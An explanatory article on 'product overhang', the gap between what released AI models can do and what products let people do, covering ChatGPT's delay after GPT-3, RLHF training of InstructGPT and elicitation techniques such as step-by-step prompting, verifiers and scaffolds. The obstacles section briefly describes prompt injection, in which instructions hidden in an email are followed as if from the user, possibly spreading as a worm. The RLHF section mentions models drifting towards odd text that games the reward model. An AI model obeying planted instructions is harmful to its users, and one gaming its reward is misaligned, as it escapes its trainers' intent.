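# Product overhang: what AI models can already do before products let people use it

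## What is product overhang, and how does it differ from other gaps between ability and use?

Product overhang is the gap between what a released artificial intelligence (AI) model can do and what any available product lets people do with it. Boris Cherny, who created the programming tool Claude Code at the AI company Anthropic, described the idea in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, an interview from shortly before June 2026. He recalled that when he joined Anthropic in late 2024, programming products mostly finished lines of code that a person had begun to type. He and his colleagues suspected that the model could do much more but that nobody had built a product that let it. That suspicion led to Claude Code. In 2026, with the tool in wide use, Cherny thought the gap remained: "The model can do all these things, and there's no product that lets it."

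In the same answer, though, Cherny also attributed the state of those early products to the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model of the day, was not yet very good, and he thought fancy autocomplete was the best it could do. Both explanations may be partly right. If a missing product held people back, a small team with a good idea could change what millions of people do without any scientific advance, but if the model was too weak, the product had to wait for a better one. Much of the argument about product overhang is about which explanation fits a given case.

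### Models, scaffolds and products

The models at issue are mostly large language models, programs that take in text and predict what is likely to come next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which computers run through an enormous amount of text, compare the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. The resulting model continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to answer questions or carry out requests. Developers add that tendency through post-training, which is further training on, for example, good answers, people's ratings of answers, or problems with checkable solutions. The weights then stay the same until someone trains the model again.

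Ordinary customers can do little with a model's weights, so many AI companies offer an API (application programming interface), a paid connection through which developers send text to a model from their own software. Developers can then write a scaffold, also known as a harness, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. An agent is a model in a scaffold that takes many steps towards a goal with little human input. With an agent such as Claude Code, a programmer describes a change, and the model reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if something breaks.

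The API complicates the definition of product overhang a little, because a skilled programmer with API access can get a model to do almost anything it is able to do. Here, a product means something people can use for a task without writing software of their own. In *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that the lack of such products had already affected who used the models. OpenAI and Anthropic had concentrated on models and left users to find the applications. The early adopters included a disproportionate number of bad actors, because they were motivated to work out how to adapt a raw model to their purposes, while everyday users wanted something easy.

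### Three gaps and a test

There are three different reasons people might not use everything a model can do, and the phrase "capability overhang" loosely covers all of them.

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through better prompting, tools, extra computation or light training. An elicitation overhang consists of abilities that a trained model has but that no known method of this kind has yet brought out. With product overhang, somebody has usually seen the ability at work, perhaps in a demonstration or a private script, but no product on the market offers it. An adoption overhang is the gap between what available products can do and what people and organisations use them for.

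The three gaps differ in what people would need before they could benefit from an ability, assuming the model's weights stay the same. If they need a new technique, the gap is one of elicitation. If they need a piece of software or a service, it is a product overhang. If users or their employers need to change their habits, it is an adoption overhang. If the task requires better weights, the model could not do it in the first place, and there was no overhang of any kind.

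Repeated attempts are a fairly clear example of elicitation. A model's output varies at random from one run to the next, and Narayanan and Kapoor noted that retrying a task tens, thousands or even millions of times is a good way to raise the chance of success. If a model solves a certain problem on 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.9^*k*, or about 88% when *k* is 20. The model's weights don't change. The improvement comes from adding a procedure for retrying and some way of recognising the right answer among the twenty.

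Adoption is the natural label for a figure in OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026): among people who use the company's paid ChatGPT Enterprise service at least monthly, 19% have never used its data analysis feature. The feature exists and their employer has paid for it. (Some of the 19% may simply have no data to analyse, in which case nothing is going to waste.)

Reasoning models fall between product overhang and adoption overhang. These models use extra computation to work through a problem before answering, and Narayanan, in a 2025 conversation with the technology publisher O'Reilly, said they could do a lot that other models could not. Yet about a year after the first ones came out, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users used one on a given day. Narayanan took the figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and read them as proof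 that users' habits and skills are the real bottleneck. The low use looks like adoption overhang because people could already select these models, but the product also seems to have contributed. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switcher that decides automatically when to reason at length, and Narayanan and Kapoor reported the next month in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the use of reasoning had risen dramatically. Use rose without any retraining of users, which suggests that the earlier product, which required people to know which model to pick, was at least as much of a problem as slow habits. GPT-5 also brought new weights, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the switcher.

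### How the meaning of "overhang" moved

Writers on AI risk had earlier used "hardware overhang" to mean having enough computing power to run far more capable AI than anyone yet knew how to program, so that one advance in software could have sudden effects. The term "capability overhang" was in use by 2022. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, gave one of its clearest statements in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *Import AI 321*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2023) wrote that GPT-4 had a capability overhang, just as GPT-3 had before it. He said that neither OpenAI nor the companies deploying the model knew the true extent of its abilities at release. People would find out together over the following years, and until then nobody could know the full range of harmful uses either. He thought the applications shown in the first week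 were "the comparatively dumb ones".

That is mainly a claim about elicitation, meaning that the abilities were there but nobody had found them. It is also partly a claim about products, because Clark expected many people to find the abilities by using the models and trying many things. Cherny's idea is narrower. His team already suspected what the model could do but lacked the software that would let it do so.

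The same issue of Clark's newsletter described a case that is hard to classify with the fixed-weights test. Stanford researchers took Meta's LLaMA model and trained it a little further on examples of instruction-following that they had generated with a stronger OpenAI model. The data cost about $500 and the training about $100. In a blind comparison of answers, the resulting model, Alpaca, won 90 times and the OpenAI model 89 times. The low cost suggests that LLaMA already had most of what it needed, since $100 of computing cannot put much knowledge into a model. But Clark suspected that Alpaca did well because its training pushed it to imitate a far more expensive system, and he called the resemblance superficial. Such light training counts as elicitation by the usual definition, even though it alters the weights. The difference between drawing out an ability and adding one is a matter of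 degree, so the test cannot sharply separate the two.

By January 2026 OpenAI had shifted the meaning of the phrase towards adoption. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries capture from them. The company's report on the subject, from the same month, instead compares what the tools can do with how typical users use them. The two measures differ because a firm may use a tool heavily and gain little. In *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, applied the term to a gap between those who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. This definition compares users with other users and leaves out the model's undiscovered or unpackaged abilities.

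Who seems responsible for the gap also depends on what it is called. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, suspected that OpenAI talked about a gap between what models can do and what people do with them to avoid admitting that it lacked clear product-market fit, meaning a product that a large group of customers plainly wants. Customers need training if the problem is adoption, but the company needs a better product if Evans is right.

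### Why separate models from products?

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the fullest argument for distinguishing models from products. It separates AI methods, AI applications and AI adoption, and argues that the three move on different timescales, with the large economic effects taking decades. The scheme, whose stages are invention, innovation and diffusion, draws on older research into how technologies spread. In an example from Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, creating the next version of a large language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

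In slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan splits diffusion into two stages, making four stages in total, and gives each its own example, kind of measurement and causes of delay.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention: methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests of models) | Researchers herding into the same ideas |
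| Innovation: products and applications | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which compare people's work with and without the tool | The gap between capability and reliability |
| Diffusion: early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users' learning curves |
| Diffusion: adaptation | Software tailored to each customer | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

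Product overhang is the gap between the first two rows, and adoption overhang is the gap between the second row and the rest. Elicitation falls within the invention row, where a benchmark score may rise because somebody found a better way to run the same model.

One of the main reasons for the separation, shown in the measurement column, is that evidence about a model can be poor evidence about a product. Narayanan's example is the finding that AI can pass the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. Lawyers' work isn't answering exam questions, so a pass doesn't show whether they would find a tool built on the model useful. Benchmarks also reward a model for completing a task much of the time, but customers need it to work reliably. This difference is called the capability-reliability gap.

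Product builders, unlike model builders, also have to deal with people's expectation that software will behave the same way every time. Narayanan told O'Reilly that developers were still early in working out how to meet that expectation with an unreliable technology, and that launches which violated it had gone very badly. He and Kapoor argue more generally in the newsletter that many limits on what AI achieves lie outside the AI systems, so a better technical design cannot remove them. They conclude that the effects on society will be gradual even if models keep improving fast. That conclusion depends on the later stages being slow too, and a gap between models and products does not show that they are.

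### Five obstacles between a model and a product

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor listed five problems developers have to deal with when turning a language model into a consumer product: cost, reliability, privacy, safety and security, and the user interface. They blamed the companies for part of the trouble, arguing that the models' generality had let developers fool themselves into treating a prompt as a replacement for a carefully designed product.

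Cost limits even a plain chatbot. If the software feeds the whole conversation back into the model before every reply, each reply costs more as the conversation grows, so the developer has to decide how much of it the bot can keep track of. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that the cost of a given level of capability had fallen more than a hundredfold in 18 months. They still expected cost to matter, because cheaper runs allow more retries, which improve accuracy.

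Their example of reliability is an AI travel agent that books holidays to the correct destination 90% of the time. It is capable of the task but will fail as a product. They doubted that the techniques that get a system to 90% would get it to 100%, and considered it an open question whether anyone can build a deterministic system from random components.

To be of much help, an assistant needs access to personal information, which people may refuse to give. Microsoft announced a feature that would take screenshots every few seconds to give its Copilot assistant a record of the user's activity, then backtracked after an outcry. Access to personal information also makes security harder. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the assistant will read, such as an email, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. Narayanan and Kapoor worried about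 a worm that would spread this way from one person's assistant to the next, though when they wrote, they had seen only demonstrations.

The interface has to make up for any lack of reliability. A chatbot can offer a button that regenerates a bad answer, but an assistant that buys flights needs to let the customer step in before it spends the money, without asking so many tiresome questions that the customer would rather have booked the flights alone.

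These obstacles differ in how far they can be removed without changing the model's weights. A company can redesign an interface or change how it handles personal data without touching the model, so delays from those causes are entirely product overhang. Cost is partly product overhang, because engineers can find cheaper ways to run the same weights, but the hundredfold fall that Narayanan and Kapoor cite compares GPT-3.5 with a later, different model. Security depends both on how readily the model follows planted instructions and on what the product lets it access. Reliability is harder to classify, because if a model books the wrong city one time in ten, a critic can fairly say that it cannot yet book holidays and that the shortcoming is in the model rather than the product.

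Builders with an imperfect model can choose work that doesn't require perfection. Narayanan and Kapoor mention ad targeting, fraud detection and weather forecasting, where a system is useful as soon as it beats the existing method. Builders can also make mistakes easy to catch. Cherny told Platformer about a trip for which Cowork, another Anthropic agent, booked eight flights and five hotels over a couple of hours. One hotel cost something like $5,000 a night, so he told Cowork to rebook it, but he was delighted with the rest. Twelve good bookings out of thirteen is 92%, hardly better than the travel agent that Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed, although an overpriced room is a milder error than the wrong destination. This is one anecdote from a man whose company sells the product, and he was checking the results. The model could already book travel in 2026 for a customer who checks its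 work, but it wasn't reliable enough for one who wants to hand over a credit card and forget about it.

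## Why did ChatGPT come more than two years after GPT-3?

ChatGPT is probably the best-known supposed case of product overhang. OpenAI opened an API to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in June 2020. It launched ChatGPT almost 30 months later, on 30 November 2022. Heaven (2023) reported in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that OpenAI's own staff saw the chatbot as a more polished version of a two-year-old technology. This might suggest that the ability already existed in 2020 and only a chat window was missing.

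ChatGPT ran on a newer model than the GPT-3 of 2020. OpenAI had taken a model from its GPT-3.5 series and trained it further on conversations. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, came between the two.

| Date | Event | Months before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | OpenAI opens the GPT-3 API to selected developers | Almost 30 |
| January 2021 | An early InstructGPT model enters the API as a beta | 22 |
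| November 2021 | OpenAI ends the waiting list for the API | 12 |
| 27 January 2022 | InstructGPT becomes the API's default model | 10 |
| Early 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-3.5; a version is in the API by about March | 8 |
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 but does not release it | 3 |
| October and November 2022 | OpenAI stops requiring approval, then registration, of developers' apps | 1 or less |
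| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | 0 |

### How OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions

GPT-3 had no post-training, so it might follow a question with more questions, as many web pages do. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models do what users want, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might respond with similar requests about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see.

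Skilled users could get round the problem with a few-shot prompt, which puts several examples of requests and good answers before the real request, so that another good answer becomes the likely continuation. OpenAI wanted a model that didn't need such examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps the company used to build one.

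The first step was instruction tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, which came from its customers and from the contractors themselves. It then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

Next, the contractors ranked answers that the models had written. They saw between four and nine answers to each prompt, and since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, the researchers got many comparisons from each one. They used the rankings to train a separate reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, *r*. The difference between two scores determines how likely a contractor is to prefer answer A to answer B:

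P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and to 95% if A scores three points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to give high probability to the choices the contractors made.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Nobody has to read each answer. However, the reward model is only an approximation of human judgement, and a language model trained hard against it may drift towards strange text that happens to score well. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score, so that the quantity to maximise was

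*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log[*π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*₀(*y* | *x*)]

Here *π*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the current model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, *π*₀ is the same probability for the model just after instruction tuning, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become far more likely since then needs a correspondingly higher score to offset the penalty. The researchers also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, because without it the model got worse at several academic tests.

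The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Before applying it to GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers had used the same steps to train models to write summaries. They published that work in 2020, so the basic method was available at about the time the API opened.

### How much better was InstructGPT?

Ouyang and colleagues compared the models on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of the training set, and had contractors judge the answers. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which was the same size, 85% of the time. When GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. Two of the researchers had found this prompt by each spending an hour competing to write the best one. It cut InstructGPT's lead over an even split from 35 points to 21, and more effort might have reduced the lead further.

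The contractors also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. The small model's advantage came from being trained to do what people asked, since it can't have contained more knowledge than GPT-3.

Two features of the comparison may have favored InstructGPT over GPT-3. The contractors who judged the answers had also helped train InstructGPT, and the test prompts came from people who were using an early version of it. Ouyang and colleagues checked both. Contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, and the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

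A more serious limitation is that preference differs from ability. By the contractors' classification, about 46% of the customers' prompts asked the model to generate text and 11% asked it to brainstorm, so the comparison mostly rewarded pleasant, relevant writing. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the small InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the supplied text, the InstructGPT models still invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. That is a large improvement, but users would still need to check the answers carefully.

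The new training used less than 2% of the computation and data of GPT-3's original training, which limited how much the model could learn from it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) therefore suggested that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach through prompting alone. If so, much of the delay before January 2022 came from an elicitation overhang. A company that couldn't retrain GPT-3 could not have removed that overhang through better product design.

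### From instructions to conversation

The difference between InstructGPT and ChatGPT is harder to identify. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described much the same training method with different data. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogue. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from conversations with the chatbot, and OpenAI ran several rounds of reinforcement learning.

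The same post compared how InstructGPT and ChatGPT responded to a user who asked about the time Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT described how excited Columbus was to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview why he thought chat data had improved the model. The contractors had found it hard to say what completing a text helpfully meant, and the task was confusing for the model too. People have a much better intuition for how a helpful robot should behave in conversation, so the chat data gave more coherent results, and the model became better at recognising what it did not know.

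Still, Schulman told Heaven that the models' raw abilities on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially. He thought ChatGPT was easier to use and better at inferring what people wanted. Leike said in the same interviews that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than what OpenAI already had, and that the same basic models had been in the API for almost a year. Liam Fedus, another of its builders, agreed that the method was similar but said the conversational data had a big positive effect.

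These statements are consistent if the benchmarks missed something important. Standard test questions are usually clear and have a correct answer, while a member of the public may ask a vague question, or one based on a false assumption, and then want to follow up. Conversation training could make a model much more useful to such a person without changing its benchmark scores. In that case, the training improved the model itself, and the chat window does not account for the whole difference.

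### Products that people built on GPT-3

Companies were already selling products built on GPT-3 before ChatGPT came out. AI Dungeon, a text adventure game first built on GPT-2, offered GPT-3 to paying players from the summer of 2020. The player types any action and the model writes what happens next. Jasper, which launched in 2021, used GPT-3 to write advertisements, blog posts and other marketing copy. By October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, investors valued Jasper at $1.5 billion.

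Both products suited a model that wrote fluently but often got facts wrong. A fantasy game does not need to be factually accurate, and a marketing writer can read three versions of an advertisement, discard two and correct the third in less time than it would take to write one. Both companies also wrote the prompts themselves, so their customers did not have to learn how.

But there were few successes of this kind. In a 2025 Stratechery interview, *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman said that copywriting was the only category in which people had built a real business on the GPT-3 API. Developers had more than a year to find others, and demonstrations of GPT-3 writing code had shown them from the start that it could do more than write advertisements. Their lack of success suggests that the model was a large part of the problem.

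In 2020 Jason Rohrer, a game designer, also put a chat window on GPT-3. His website, Project December, let people talk to ready-made characters or create their own. One man made an imitation of his dead fiancée, and his conversations with it later attracted a lot of attention. He had found the ready-made characters disappointing, and the Shakespeare one tended to ramble. Project December showed that the interface was easy to build and that some people badly wanted it. It was far less successful than ChatGPT, but it was a small project that charged users, and OpenAI soon objected to it.

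Google had its own chatbots in this period, Meena and LaMDA. Schulman told Patel that, judging by the examples in Google's papers, they were good at conversation but suited more to fun, such as playing a character, than to practical work such as fixing code. Google had not released them to outside developers, so they are not cases of product overhang.

### OpenAI's rules on chatbots

For much of the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, a developer building something like ChatGPT on GPT-3 would have needed OpenAI's permission and probably would not have got it. OpenAI limited chatbots to "a clear business or user-value purpose", according to a reply in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a discussion on its developer forum. Another reply on the forum, in *Is it allowed if I use the API*, said that open-ended conversation was not allowed at all, because users might become attached to the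 bot, misuse it, or rely on it for medical or legal advice.

The rules affected developers' products. The developer who started the first of those discussions complained that OpenAI had disallowed an app halfway through its development. In 2021 OpenAI told Rohrer to dilute Project December or shut it down, and to add an automated monitoring tool. Rohrer refused to add the tool, and OpenAI withdrew his access to its models, NDTV reported.

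OpenAI relaxed its controls in stages. When it ended the waiting list in November 2021, it said that its safeguards now allowed it to admit more developers, although it still prohibited adult content and some other material that its filters could not reliably judge. Until 25 October 2022, developers needed approval for their apps, and until 9 November they had to register them, according to the change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies*. ChatGPT came out three weeks later. It is unclear whether the ban on open-ended chat lasted as long as the approval process.

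Altman has said he expected someone else to build a chatbot like ChatGPT, which seems rather odd given this history. He recalled that the model for ChatGPT was in the API for about ten months before OpenAI made the chatbot. He believed people wanted to interact with these models through dialogue, and said OpenAI kept trying to get developers to build such a product, but they "wouldn't quite do it". OpenAI may have encouraged them in 2022, but a start-up that remembered what had happened to Project December had good reason not to stake its future on a general chatbot.

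The rules were partly a response to how the models behaved, not purely a product delay. One participant in the forum discussion had built a general-knowledge chatbot on GPT-3 and found it very good on questions such as where to go in Hawaii. But when the same person asked whether it was racist to use a certain racist word, the bot said it was not, and it gave the same answer to variations of the question. Content filters, which this developer had left off, might have caught some of these answers. Better training also made it easier to justify letting the public talk to the model. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that training on human preferences had taught ChatGPT to refuse many requests.

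### Why OpenAI waited, and then didn't

OpenAI could have released its own chatbot at any time, despite its rules for developers. Altman told Stratechery that the company had discussed one even before it opened the API but thought the model was not good enough. Later it noticed that developers were using the Playground, a web page for testing prompts, to chat with the model about any topic. From November 2021, people could sign up and type to GPT-3 there without writing any software, which complicates the explanation that GPT-3 lacked a product. But the Playground was a tool for developers, and users paid for the text they processed after a free allowance. ChatGPT was free and required no knowledge of prompts.

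Schulman told Patel that work on the chat model took up most of 2022. It grew out of WebGPT, an earlier project that used a web browser to answer questions. Schulman's team saw that people naturally want to ask follow-up questions, so they made the next version conversational. They built it on GPT-3.5, which turned out to be good at helping with code. Friends and family of the staff tried it. Then, in August, OpenAI finished training GPT-4, and everyone got excited about that and "forgot about chat for a little while".

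Accounts of what happened next differ. According to a Forbes report quoted by Willison (2025), Altman and colleagues decided that autumn to shelve the chatbot in favour of products for particular fields. They changed their minds in November, when the alternatives had failed to catch on inside the company and tools such as the image generator Stable Diffusion were taking off. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that none of them had thought the chatbot was really useful. Altman told Stratechery that the plan had been to launch a chatbot with GPT-4 in January, and did not mention shelving it. He said many people feared that a chatbot with GPT-3.5 would impress nobody, but he worried that releasing GPT-4 and a chat interface together would be too much of a shock. He therefore decided to release the interface first with the weaker model.

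In both versions, staff who had got used to GPT-4 undervalued what they already had. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, recalled in a podcast (OpenAI, 2025) that shortly before the launch Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions and found only about five of the answers acceptable. The night before the launch, the company was still debating whether to go ahead. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT passed a million users in five days.

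OpenAI put little work into the product itself. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said on the same podcast that he thought the project had not started "weeks before" the launch. He presumably meant the public website, since the model had been in development for much longer. The first version did not save users' past conversations. Turley told another podcast, BG2Pod, that it was free because OpenAI intended it as a demonstration and planned to wind it down after a month.

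If the website took only weeks to build, the difficulty of building it explains almost none of the delay. On the product side, OpenAI lacked the belief that the public would want it. Sutskever's test also shows that the doubters had some reason to doubt the model. A system that answers half of a person's hard questions well can seem like a failure to someone who wants an expert, even if it amazes someone who has never seen a computer answer such questions.

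### How much of the wait was for a product?

From June 2020 to January 2022, developers who used the API got a model that continued text and needed careful prompting, unless they chose the InstructGPT beta. The state of the model, if that includes its post-training, best explains most of this part of the delay. Altman thought the model was not good enough for a chatbot, and what happened with Project December and the many attempts to find a business in GPT-3 fits that view.

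The lack of a product could explain more of the last ten months of the gap. Schulman told Patel that if outside developers had been able to train GPT-3.5 further, they could have made something "decently close" to ChatGPT, though it would have taken several rounds of training and wouldn't have been trivial. A chat interface on an instruction-following model that OpenAI released shortly before ChatGPT would also have come fairly close, but that model was less accurate about facts and about its own limits.

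Altman's ten months are probably an upper limit for this period, because the model in the API was similar to ChatGPT's but not the same. The version of GPT-3.5 available to developers from about March had learned by imitating highly rated answers. OpenAI added a version trained with full reinforcement learning only days before ChatGPT appeared. Opinions differ on how much the difference mattered. Some developers who used the models regularly saw a much bigger improvement from the original GPT-3 to the March version than from the March version to the November one, which would support the view that the product was late.

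The low estimate of the product delay is the roughly three months between about August 2022, when OpenAI had a chat assistant that friends and family could use, and ChatGPT's release. OpenAI spent some of that time combining the chat data with the instruction data, which improved the model. A reasonable estimate is that a missing product accounts for three to ten months of the almost thirty-month wait, or a tenth to a third of it. OpenAI spent most of the rest training a better base model and learning how to make it helpful. By this estimate, the product delay was at most half the two years that people often claim.

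The two-year figure holds only if the InstructGPT beta of January 2021 was already good enough. People preferred the small InstructGPT model to the larger GPT-3, which gives this view some support because it shows that they valued helpful behaviour more than size. But that small model was trained with the full three-step method, whereas the January 2021 version had learned only from demonstrations. A chatbot with the weaker coding and factual knowledge of 2021 might also have held people's interest only briefly.

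OpenAI's rules make the delay hard to explain. If developers had been free to release general chatbots in 2021 and all of them had failed, that would have been good evidence that the model was too weak. But OpenAI restricted such chatbots, so the absence of a successful one is weaker evidence. When OpenAI released its own, it changed the training, interface, price and audience at the same time. Most of the testimony about what mattered comes from people at OpenAI who spoke after ChatGPT had succeeded. The most useful missing comparison is the original GPT-3 with the same conversation training, offered free to the public. Nobody seems to have tried that before ChatGPT.

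## How much more can be drawn out of a model that is already trained?

OpenAI's instruction training made GPT-3 far more helpful and took few resources. Many other ways of drawing ability out of a model (elicitation) take even fewer, and some need no training at all. How much these techniques can achieve affects what counts as product overhang. A company that lacks the right technique has an elicitation problem, even if its customers notice only a missing product.

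### How the main techniques work

The few-shot prompt was one of the earliest techniques. Its examples seem mostly to show the model which task to do rather than teach it how. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) tested an OpenAI model on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. The model got 17.7% right with no examples, 33.7% with two and 33.8% with eight. If the examples had been teaching it arithmetic, the extra six should have raised its score more.

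Step-by-step reasoning made a much bigger difference. Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples and began the model's answer with the sentence "Let's think step by step", then used a second prompt to get the final number. The score on MultiArith rose from 17.7% to 78.7%, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 10.4% to 40.7%. The sentence helps because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. Writing out intermediate results gives the model more computation before it answers, and it can use those results in predicting what comes next. The sentence made little difference on arithmetic problems that don't need several steps, and on a test of common sense the score fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

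Developers have since trained models to reason at length without being asked, so prompting them to reason step by step now helps less. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 57 harnesses that AI models had written for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The 45 harnesses that forced it to reason step by step averaged 76.5% on tests of social reasoning, against 75.8% for the other 12. This 0.7-point difference is far smaller than the 61 points that a step-by-step prompt added on MultiArith, a math test, in 2022, though the comparison is rough because the harnesses differed in other ways and the social reasoning tests were not mathematical.

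Sampling many answers helps if there is some way to choose among them. The simplest way is a majority vote, which works when the wrong answers differ from each other. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. Over a hundred attempts, the right answer will almost certainly get the most votes. But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, voting makes the result worse. On GSM8K, voting raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from 43.0% to 70.1%, with the model reasoning step by step in both cases.

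A verifier, which is a model trained to judge whether a solution is correct, can also pick out a right answer that only a minority of attempts reach. This depends on solutions being easier to check than to produce. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which a model with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem and submitted the one that a verifier rated highest. The smaller model with a verifier beat a model with 175 billion weights that had trained on the same problems but had no verifier.

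Tools take over work that a language model does badly. A calculator gives exact answers where the model might be slightly off, and a search engine supplies facts that the weights do not contain. Toolformer, a model with under 7 billion weights that researchers trained to use such tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates, though its translation tool did not significantly improve its translations. Some of the ability then comes from the tools, while the model decides when to use them and what to do with the results.

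A scaffold can also give the model feedback. In LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), for example, a model writes a program, sees the result of running it, comments on what went wrong and explores several alternatives. An error message contains information that was not in the original question, and the model can use it in the next attempt. With LATS, GPT-3.5 did better on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, than the stronger GPT-4 did with an ordinary few-shot prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimated that LATS used about 80 times as much computation per problem as a single answer.

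Most of these techniques use more computation on each answer. To some extent, developers can choose whether to use computation this way or for training. In tests of AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, a version with 300 million weights and a million attempts at each problem beat a version with 9 billion weights and a thousand attempts, although the larger model had taken about 100 times as much computation to train. The extra attempts were useful because each problem came with example tests, and the system discarded programs that failed them. Generating a million drafts would help much less with business plans, since nobody has a quick test for a good one.

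### Measuring the gain in training compute

It is hard to say whether a 30-point rise on a maths test is a bigger improvement than a 10-point rise on a test of general knowledge. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted such gains into a common unit, the extra computation that developers would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. Let *C* be the computation that went into training a model, and let *C*′ be the computation needed to train a model that does equally well without the technique. Then

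compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

Few-shot prompting, which means putting examples in the prompt, is a simple case. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes, all on 300 billion tokens, so the computation used to train each was roughly proportional to its number of weights. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the version with 6.7 billion weights scored higher with examples in the prompt than the version with 175 billion did without them. The larger version took about 26 times as much computation to train (175 / 6.7). Matching the smaller model's score without examples would have taken even more, so the compute-equivalent gain is above 26. On two other tests, the smaller model with examples beat only the version with 13 billion weights without them, a gain of about 2.

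Davidson and colleagues applied this method to published results for fourteen techniques, including these:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost per answer, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, less elsewhere | None | 5 to 50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
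| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 |
| Tool use (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 on programming | None | 80 |
| Further training on cleaned scientific papers | Over 67 on hard maths, about 5 on easier tests | 10% | 1 |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied improved models more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. The extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues used an estimate of about $50 million for the computation to train GPT-4, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000, not counting researchers' salaries. Even so, far more people can afford to improve an existing model than to train one, which has consequences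 for safety testing.

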